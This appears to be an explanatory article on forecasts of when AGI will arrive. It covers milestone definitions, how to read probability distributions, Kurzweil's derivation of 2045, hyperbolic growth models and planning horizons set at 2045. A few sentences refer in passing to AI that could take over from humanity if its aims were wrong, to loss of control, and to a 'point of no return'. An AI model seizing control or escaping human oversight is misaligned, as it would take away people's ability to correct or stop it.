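# Predicted years for AGI, and 2045 as a planning horizon for transformative AI

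## What does a predicted year for AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads, forecasters and commentators have predicted the year of its arrival for decades, and people in the field call these estimates "timelines". Predicted years now range from 2027 to the end of this century and beyond. One of the oldest and most repeated is 2045, for which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a point after which change driven by machine intelligence is too fast or too deep to foresee.

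The estimates can change a lot in a few days. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic, a leading developer, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Several prominent forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most extreme of the new dates remain outliers even among people who fear such systems, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. A predicted year is therefore hard to use without the date of the prediction. It also needs a definition of what is being predicted, and forecasters' definitions differ more than their shared terms suggest.

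### The milestones

There is no agreed test for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report drafted by language models and checked by staff at the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a stricter definition. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. A system could meet the RAND report's definition years before it met this one. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus need a test that a referee can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the definition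 and so probably makes the predicted date earlier.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers, and its meaning has shifted. In the questionnaire for Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers since 2016, uses the term for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second definition is much stricter, but the two are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues give the strict definition in their summary and the lenient one in their chapter of definitions, and later apply the lenient one to results that AI Impacts obtained with the strict one.

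AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, the point when every occupation could be fully automated. In the latest round, the predicted date was 56 years later than the date for HLMI, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. One would expect the two dates to be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation is doubtful, because the question is about when machines *could* take over every occupation, whether or not they are deployed. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

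Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. The philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and some later forecasters have translated this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a less demanding definition, which is AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

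Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, although many people use the word loosely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the new forecasts in November 2026, describes it as AI that can do approximately everything better than "you", a standard that varies with the reader and is usually lower. Many forecasters expect superintelligence to follow from an intelligence explosion, the accelerating progress that would result if AI did the research that improves AI. For that reason, the AI Futures Project also forecasts a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

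None of these thresholds is sharp, so two people could watch the same machines in the same year and disagree about whether a forecast had come true. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from far off can sensibly plan for the stretch inside it, but once there they cannot agree on the moment they entered. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher but finds the matter debatable.

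### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a predicted year may refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is when a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when firms and governments build the system into products and daily work. The third is transformation, when its effects become measurable on a large scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

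It is unclear how far apart the events lie. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help deploy itself. But Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, that even a superintelligence might start out like a brilliant graduate, without practical experience, tacit knowledge or anybody's trust. He estimates that it could need anywhere from six months to 20 years before it could do senior work, depending on the job, because some of what senior people know comes from living through events that happen once a decade, and running more copies of the system would not make those events happen sooner.

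Different people need forecasts of different events. A labour ministry can watch for economic effects and adjust. Someone worried about weapons or loss of control needs to know when a dangerous capability will first exist, since it can do harm before its owner sells it to anyone. Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the moment when humans no longer take part in AI research and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI has any measurable effect on employment.

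### One forecast, several years

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and a single year only summarizes it. The *mode* is the most likely single year. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. An *80% interval* runs from the year when that chance reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

The mode and median of an AGI forecast nearly always differ, because the probabilities have a long right tail instead of forming a symmetrical bell curve. The probability rises quickly to a peak in the near future and then falls slowly over decades, partly because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but has no latest possible date.

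Uncertainty about speed has the same effect, because overestimating the rate of progress shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some measure of ability must double ten more times. At an estimated three doublings a year, this would take three years and four months. If the true rate is five a year, the date is 16 months earlier than estimated, and if it is one a year, the date is six years and eight months later.

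AGI is also hard to date for reasons specific to AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord observes that systems keep going from poor to near-perfect marks on one test after another, and that nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Developers cannot keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate forever. If larger systems have not produced AGI by the early or mid-2030s, it may require a new idea, and it is hard to predict when new ideas will arrive.

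Kokotajlo's forecast of early 2026 shows what happens when a reader compresses such a distribution. Ord reported it on 18 March 2026. The milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the probability among American presidential terms:

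| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later date | 24% | – |

A journalist could accurately have reported Kokotajlo's forecast as "Forecaster names 2028 as most likely year for AGI", "Forecaster sees even odds of AGI by 2030" or "Forecaster: AGI may not arrive until after 2050". The years in these headlines span more than two decades. Although 2028 was his most likely year, Kokotajlo thought AGI by then unlikely, giving a 73% chance that it would come later. His figures also imply a 10% to 24% chance that AGI would arrive after 2045, even though he is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines.

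In January 2026 *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they had compared an old mode with a new median. They had also mistaken a default display on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's view had changed, but by less than a comparison with 2027 implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median moved from 2028 to December 2030.

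That distribution is still a useful example of how to read one, but it no longer represents Kokotajlo's opinion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, came out on 10 November 2026, five days after the METR report, and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In the spring, Kokotajlo's own figure for the same event had been no higher than 27%.

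### What people use a year for

A year in a headline may not be a forecast. When it is a median forecast, as Kokotajlo's 2030 was, the forecaster thinks there is about a 50% chance that the event will happen later. An uneventful 2030 would therefore have been only weak evidence against him. But Ord remarks that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Ord expects this to damage the reputation of people who warn about AI if 2027 passes uneventfully.

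The year he has in mind comes from *AI 2027*, an illustrative scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. A scenario follows one path in detail so that readers can think it through. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then added many details that they knew were each improbable. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in January 2024, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mention in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* alongside forecasts for much earlier years. Reading both titles as predictions would wrongly suggest that the group had moved its AGI forecast back by 13 years.

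A year can also be a goal or a deadline. A company that announces it will build an automated researcher by a certain year is stating its goal, and perhaps what it wants investors and staff to believe, but not a probability. A deadline is the date by which work has to be finished. Ord treats the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for making AI safe, and a cautious person would set that deadline well before the median predicted arrival date. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, someone who could accept only a one-in-ten chance of being late would have had to finish in 2027.

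A planning horizon is the future year up to which a plan or scenario runs. A water authority that plans its investments to 2045 has chosen a span long enough for its pipes and reservoirs to matter, and is not claiming that anything will happen that year. Events cannot prove such a year wrong, though the span can turn out too short or too long for the decisions being made. The same year may also be a forecast, so readers need context to tell which is meant. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

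### Forecasts with an "if"

Many predicted years hold only under a condition, which people tend to omit when they repeat the prediction. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", while also calling for such a slowdown. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below one half, also notes that an agreement among companies or governments to hold back would lengthen the timelines.

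To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the reader has to supply the probability of the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving next year if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The milestone is likely if nobody slows down but slightly less likely than not overall, even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both forecasts.

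Many forecasts rest on an unstated assumption that investment and improvement will continue. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely makes this assumption, and that stagnation would change the analysis. Ord lists as a common mistake forecasting when AGI "could" arrive and letting the audience hear "will". The year in which AGI becomes possible if all goes well is normally earlier than the year by which it is likely to have arrived.

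Forecasts are also often conditional on AGI arriving before some distant date. For example, a forecaster may say, "If AGI comes before 2100, my median is 2060." If the same person gives only a 70% chance of AGI before 2100, the chance by 2060 is half of that, or 35%. The unconditional median is later, at the year by which about 71% of the pre-2100 probability has accumulated. If the chance of AGI before 2100 were below 50%, the forecaster's unconditional median would not fall in this century.

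## How was the year 2045 first derived?

Ray Kurzweil derived 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), mainly from the falling price of computing power. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *singularity q + a* (2005), a set of questions and answers about the book, he writes, "I set the date for the Singularity". The word "set" is accurate because Kurzweil himself chose the level of computing power that would bring about a singularity, and the price trend could show only when computing power would reach that level.

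### The calculation

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every region of a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all living people. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the remaining steps from the book. Kurzweil assumed that by 2030 the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, up from somewhat more than $100 billion in 2005. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computing power the world adds in a year would be a billion times what $1,000 buys.

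| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains (10²⁶) | equal | a billion times greater |

The jump between the two columns depends on Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth in computing is itself speeding up. His appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the doubling time of computer power at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005. He explains the acceleration with a model in which better computers help people design better ones, so knowledge of how to build them, W, grows at a rate proportional to itself. The resources that society devotes to computing also grow exponentially, as e^(kt). Multiplying the two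 effects gives dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W. The solution is a double exponential, which means that the logarithm of W grows exponentially.

Kurzweil also fitted a curve of this kind to twentieth-century computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula in his appendix is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula gives 10¹⁶, the capacity of one human brain, for 2023, but it does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049, the year the appendix states. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A trillion dollars' worth of such machines would have some 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, about one-fortieth of the billionfold mark. The discrepancy is only four years, but it shows that 2045 was a rounded judgement rather than a direct result of the formula.

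### Why human-level AI comes 16 years earlier

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, which would require only enough hardware to match one human brain and the software to run on it. He expected the hardware first. According to the questions and answers, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil observed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had already simulated a couple of dozen brain regions. He concluded that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, by the end of that decade.

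In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, an interview recorded in 2009, Kurzweil says he expects human-level machines to improve their own software and continue to gain power exponentially, expanding the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilisation a billionfold by 2045. His date for human-level machines, 2029, could therefore prove too early or too late depending on progress in understanding intelligence, whereas 2045 depends on the price of hardware and on the choice of a billionfold increase as the threshold.

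The long interval between 2029 and 2045 is hard to reconcile with the self-improvement that is supposed to happen during it. Kurzweil's hardware calculation continues the curve he had fitted to the work of human engineers, even though machines as clever as engineers would start redesigning themselves in 2029. One might expect progress to accelerate sharply soon after that, which is why many later forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion place superintelligence months or a few years after human-level AI.

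### Hardware has improved more slowly

Kurzweil's main calculation works only if price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, rises a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings, or one every five to six months if they take place between 2031 and 2045. Yet Kurzweil gives the doubling time of information technology as about a year, and adds that this means a billionfold increase in thirty years. At that rate, an increase that started in 2031 would reach a billionfold in 2061.

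The acceleration he predicted explains only part of the difference, since his formula still has a doubling time of about eight months in 2045. Much of the rest comes from the starting point, because the formula reaches 10¹⁷ in about 2026 and the calculation in the main text reaches it only in the early 2030s.

Measured trends are slower still. Epoch AI divided the performance of AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). For an earlier and longer series of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Kurzweil's own long-run figure is closer to these than to his forecast. In remarks that the website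 LifeArchitect collected under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that the computation available for a given price has risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, which works out to one doubling every 18 months over 85 years.

The level of computing power per dollar has also fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. Letters from Prometheus' essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compared the forecast for 2023 with the data in Kurzweil's latest book and found the forecast about 100 times too high. According to Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, a unit that counts one operation on 8-bit numbers as eight. This equals about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for the same date, roughly 600 times as many. He never specified how precise a "calculation" has to be,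 so the comparison could be off by a factor of several, but that would not explain a gap this large.

The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second at various doubling times, calculated first from Kurzweil's figure for the early 2030s and then from the measured level.

| Doubling time | Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2031 | Starting from 1.75 × 10¹⁴ in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | 2045 | 2044 |
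| 1 year | 2061 | 2065 |
| 1.7 years | 2082 | 2092 |
| 2 years | 2091 | 2104 |

At a doubling time of two years, the date moves back by about half a century. The year 2104 is not a realistic forecast, since no hardware trend is likely to hold for 78 years. But the calculation shows how much the 2045 date depends on an acceleration that has not appeared in chip prices.

There was once better evidence for Kurzweil's projection. Letters from Prometheus cites a 2011 study by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated humanity's total computing capacity in 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. It grew 42-fold, then 81-fold, then 130-fold over the successive seven-year periods. Extending that acceleration gives about 10³⁵ calculations per second of new capacity a year by the mid-2040s, which matches Kurzweil's figure. Letters from Prometheus questions whether a trend from those years is a good guide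 to the 2040s, and predicts that $1,000 will buy only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2045. That looks too pessimistic, since Epoch AI's trend would lead to about 4 × 10¹⁷, but even this is less than a hundred-millionth of what Kurzweil's projection requires.

The computing power sold each quarter has recently grown at close to the pace that Kurzweil's calculation needs, but most of that growth came from larger budgets. In constant dollars, the chip buyers that Epoch AI tracks spent $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Because the chips also improved, the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold, doubling roughly every six months. Kurzweil's calculation already includes a budget of a trillion dollars a year, which is only about four times the rate of late 2025. Higher spending can therefore supply about two more doublings,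 and the rest must come from cheaper computation.

### Why a billion?

AI Impacts sees no reason why a singularity should happen when yearly production reaches a billion times human capacity. If machines add the equivalent of all human brains every year in the early 2030s, that might already transform the world. The billionfold mark makes more sense as an upper bound for when something disruptive should happen. Letters from Prometheus also points out that Kurzweil never explains why he prefers a billion to a million or a trillion.

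On Kurzweil's steep curve, the choice of multiple barely affects the date. Replacing a billion with a million removes ten doublings, which at five to six months each brings the singularity forward by less than five years. At the measured rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, the same change brings it forward by 17 years. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year and price-performance improves at the measured rate from its 2026 level, machines would add one humanity's worth of computing a year from about 2041, and a billion times as much from about 2092. Someone who accepts every other step of the argument could place the singularity anywhere between those dates.

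The estimate of the brain's computing power adds uncertainty too. Kurzweil mentions estimates 100 times lower than his own, and in his appendix he calculates that simulating every connection between neurons would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his own estimate. At the low figure of 10¹⁴, $1,000 worth of AI chips already matched a brain by the end of 2025. At the high figure, matching a brain would take about another 27 years at the measured rate.

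AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares the hardware produced in a single year, rather than all the hardware in use, with the total capacity of human brains. If production doubles every year, correcting this makes the date only about a year earlier, because all the machines ever built have at most twice the capacity of the latest year's output.

### The missing software

In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Kurzweil calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and the software even more critical. He argued that the software would arrive on time because brain scanning, the databases of scans and the models built from them were all improving exponentially. But doubling the resolution of scans need not double understanding of the brain, and AI Impacts notes that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with progress in hardware. Microsoft co-founder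 Paul Allen, among others, disputed that understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

Kurzweil's general reply to such doubts is that single projects are unpredictable but their combined result is not. In the questions and answers he compares technology to a gas: nobody can follow one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics accurately describe the whole. The analogy is weak because chip prices depend on a few manufacturers, whereas a gas has so many molecules that their irregularities cancel out. Physicists can also derive a gas's behaviour from that of its molecules, but no comparable theory fixes the doubling time, which by Kurzweil's own account had fallen from three years to one within a century.

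The large AI systems of the 2020s came mainly from training neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data, without a finished model of the human brain. This undermines the argument for 2029 but not necessarily the date. If a forecast proves right but the mechanism behind it was wrong, its success is little evidence for the forecaster's next date.

### What Kurzweil has kept

Kurzweil has kept both years but changed what 2045 stands for. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he still speaks of a billionfold increase, but now people multiply their own intelligence by merging with machines. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, the increase is "many millions fold". According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s,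 and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, which covers a *Guardian* interview about the book, confirms that he stands by his 2005 predictions.

A millionfold gain for each person is not directly comparable with a billionfold gain over the whole of humanity. Still, a different threshold and slower hardware should give a different year. According to Letters from Prometheus, Kurzweil's 2024 book continues to emphasise the price of computation but avoids predicting figures for it. He still makes the argument in a 2024 interview, where the NZ Herald describes him pointing to a chart of the computing power that a dollar could buy over 85 years and saying that the line showed why the singularity was only 20 years away.

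Kurzweil responds to the hardware shortfall in remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, where he says that software gains multiply the hardware gains, so the total increase in computational efficiency is much larger than the chart suggests. This is sound in principle, because a better algorithm can do the same work with fewer calculations, but the 2005 calculation didn't include software gains. To defend 2045 on this basis, someone would have to measure how fast algorithms improve and redo the calculation with that rate, and the result could be earlier or later than 2045.

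### Curves that reach infinity

A double exponential rises faster and faster but remains finite in every year, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. In his appendix, he rejected equations that do reach infinity at a definite time, because matter and energy appear to be finite. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he explains that his Singularity involves no infinite quantity and compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see.

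Other researchers have worked with curves that do reach infinity. In exponential growth, a quantity Y grows by the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as Y gets larger:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with a and b greater than zero

Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) leaves a constant, a, on the right. The left side is then the rate of change of −Y^(−b)/b, so Y^(−b) must fall at the constant rate ab. Starting from Y₀, this gives

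Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls linearly to zero at t = 1/(abY₀^b). Since Y^(−b) equals 1/Y^b, it can only be zero if Y is infinite. The growth rate at the start is g = aY₀^b, so the time left is 1/(bg).

This happens because the doubling times shrink. When b equals 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With exponential growth, b is zero and every doubling takes equally long, so the quantity never reaches infinity.

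### 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hazards better and grow faster. The fit gave b very close to 1 and an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of five and a half years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking, and adds that the prediction looked no more plausible as 2026 approached.

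The formula predicted world population well for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway between publication and the predicted doomsday, the population was slightly above the formula's prediction. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. By the start of 2020, the formula gave more than 26 billion people, over three times the real number.

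The slowdown appeared earlier in the population's growth rate, which, according to Roodman, peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. To match the formula, growth needed to be only about 1.7% in 1968 but 3.7% in 2000. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, the population stayed near the curve for three decades after the growth rate peaked.

*End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's failure to allow for finite resources. But shortage is a poor explanation, because births fell while most people were getting richer. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. It cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and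 invested more in each. In the equation, a larger population always grows faster, but rising prosperity ended that relationship.

The date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* says that the curve still fits reasonably well if readers set doomsday at around 2100 and adjust the exponent.

### An economic explosion in 2047

Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Gross world product can keep accelerating when population does not, because it also depends on knowledge, which any number of people can use at once.

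Roodman illustrates the feedback with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth theory, which goes back to Robert Solow, avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens in the economy.

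Roodman's statistical model adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth, so a plague or a lost invention might delay the take-off by centuries. He fitted it to estimates running from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The estimate for b was 0.55. He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy merely possible, but the fitted model gave a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never explode. The median year for the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

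That range covers chance and imprecision in the fit, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Other choices of data give other years:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, data ending in 2000 | 2031 |
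| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The row that ends in 2000 includes 19 more years of history, which moved the predicted explosion 16 years later, almost as much as the time that had passed.

Roodman acknowledges that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than his model would have predicted from earlier data, and that growth since 1960 has not accelerated as much as it predicted. His preferred curve implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. With g = 3.7% and b = 0.55, 1/(bg) is 49 years, which gives a date of about 2068. American productivity shows no sign of acceleration either. Letters from Prometheus reports that it rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 and by 73% over the next 35 years.

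### What infinity says about AI

An infinite value in a model usually means that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works. Roodman's equations, for example, treat innovation as instantaneous, although new techniques take time to spread. Removing that assumption rules out infinite output but still allows an enormous increase. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He concludes that long-run growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could rise or fall steeply.

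Roodman's equation contains no variable for AI. He has good reason to name AI as the most plausible cause of another explosion, but that judgement does not come from his data. A colleague of his observes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that some growth models predict accelerating growth only if higher output leads to more people. That link broke when birth rates fell. AI able to do research could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers and so run more AI researchers. Whether and when such AI will exist depends on technology, and data on economic output since 10,000 BCE provides almost no evidence about that.

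Roodman's 2047 is not independent support for Kurzweil's 2045, because Kurzweil's year depends on a threshold he chose and Roodman's depends on which centuries of data he included. Both also assume an acceleration that recent measurements do not show. A return to Roodman's curve would be visible long before 2047, because world output would have to be growing by about 10% a year by 2030. Roodman's colleague calculates that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

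## Why is 2045 used as a planning year?

Some people use 2045 only as a setting for a scenario or an end date for a plan, so the weaknesses of Kurzweil's calculation matter little to them. For them, the year is near enough that most people now alive could expect to see it, and far enough away for the world to have changed a great deal. Others took the year directly from Kurzweil and made it a slogan or a deadline.

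### Uses that come from Kurzweil

In 2011 TIME magazine printed "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on the cover of every edition worldwide. The article was a profile of Kurzweil, and the date was his, but the cover line did not mention him. It also predicted the end of death, whereas his calculation had concerned the power of machines. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called the cover line the most mainstream endorsement of the singularity so far in the popular media, though "endorsement" is too strong for a profile of someone else's prediction. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* introduced the same profile with a different prediction, that our species may become obsolete by 2045.

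In February 2011 the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative, which aims to make people immortal by moving their minds into artificial bodies. According to ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012), its timeline starts with remotely controlled robotic avatars, continues with computer models of the brain and ends with holographic bodies. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) describes 2045 as the deadline for this "digital immortality". Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013), a report on a congress Itskov sponsored, traces the year to Kurzweil, a keynote speaker there.

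Itskov turned a forecast about computers into a goal for a different technology, the transfer of a mind out of a brain. Even with cheaper computers, people would still have to work out how to do that. Itskov was 31 when ABC News wrote about him, so he would be about 64 in 2045, his deadline.

Japanese writers call the expected moment when machines overtake human intelligence the "2045 problem". The date again comes from Kurzweil, but the word "problem" implies a difficulty to prepare for.

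### Thirty years ahead

The UK Ministry of Defence appears to have reached the same year by counting thirty years forward from 2014 and rounding 2044 to 2045. Its *Global Strategic Trends* reports describe long-term threats and opportunities for people who make defence and security policy, and it published the fifth edition, *Out to 2045*, on 30 June 2014. *Horizon Scanning* (2014), a post on a blog by government analysts, describes the report as looking thirty years ahead, and the ministry's announcement also referred to "the next 30 years" (UK Ministry of Defence, 2014).

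The fourth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* looked to 2040, the fifth to 2045, and the seventh looks to 2055. Planners who always look about thirty years ahead have to change the year with each new edition, even if they have learned nothing that would justify changing the predicted year of an event.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *FOE 35* (2015) used the ministry's 2045 report as its foundation but described the conditions in which British forces might operate in 2035, to inform decisions about future military capabilities. The two reports came out within 18 months of each other, so the ten-year difference between their horizons comes from their different purposes.

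### The Worldbuilding Contest of 2022

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, set a worldbuilding contest in 2045. Entrants had to construct a detailed imaginary world with consistent rules, and the institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for worlds that were both plausible and desirable. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries.

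Every entry had to follow the same ground rules:

- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- There has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
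- The world is not a dystopia, and its future looks bright.

Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a change in GDP, for each year. They also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045 and submitted a piece of art, music or video. Finally, they answered questions about inequality, human rights, life expectancy, whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, and how the world had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race.

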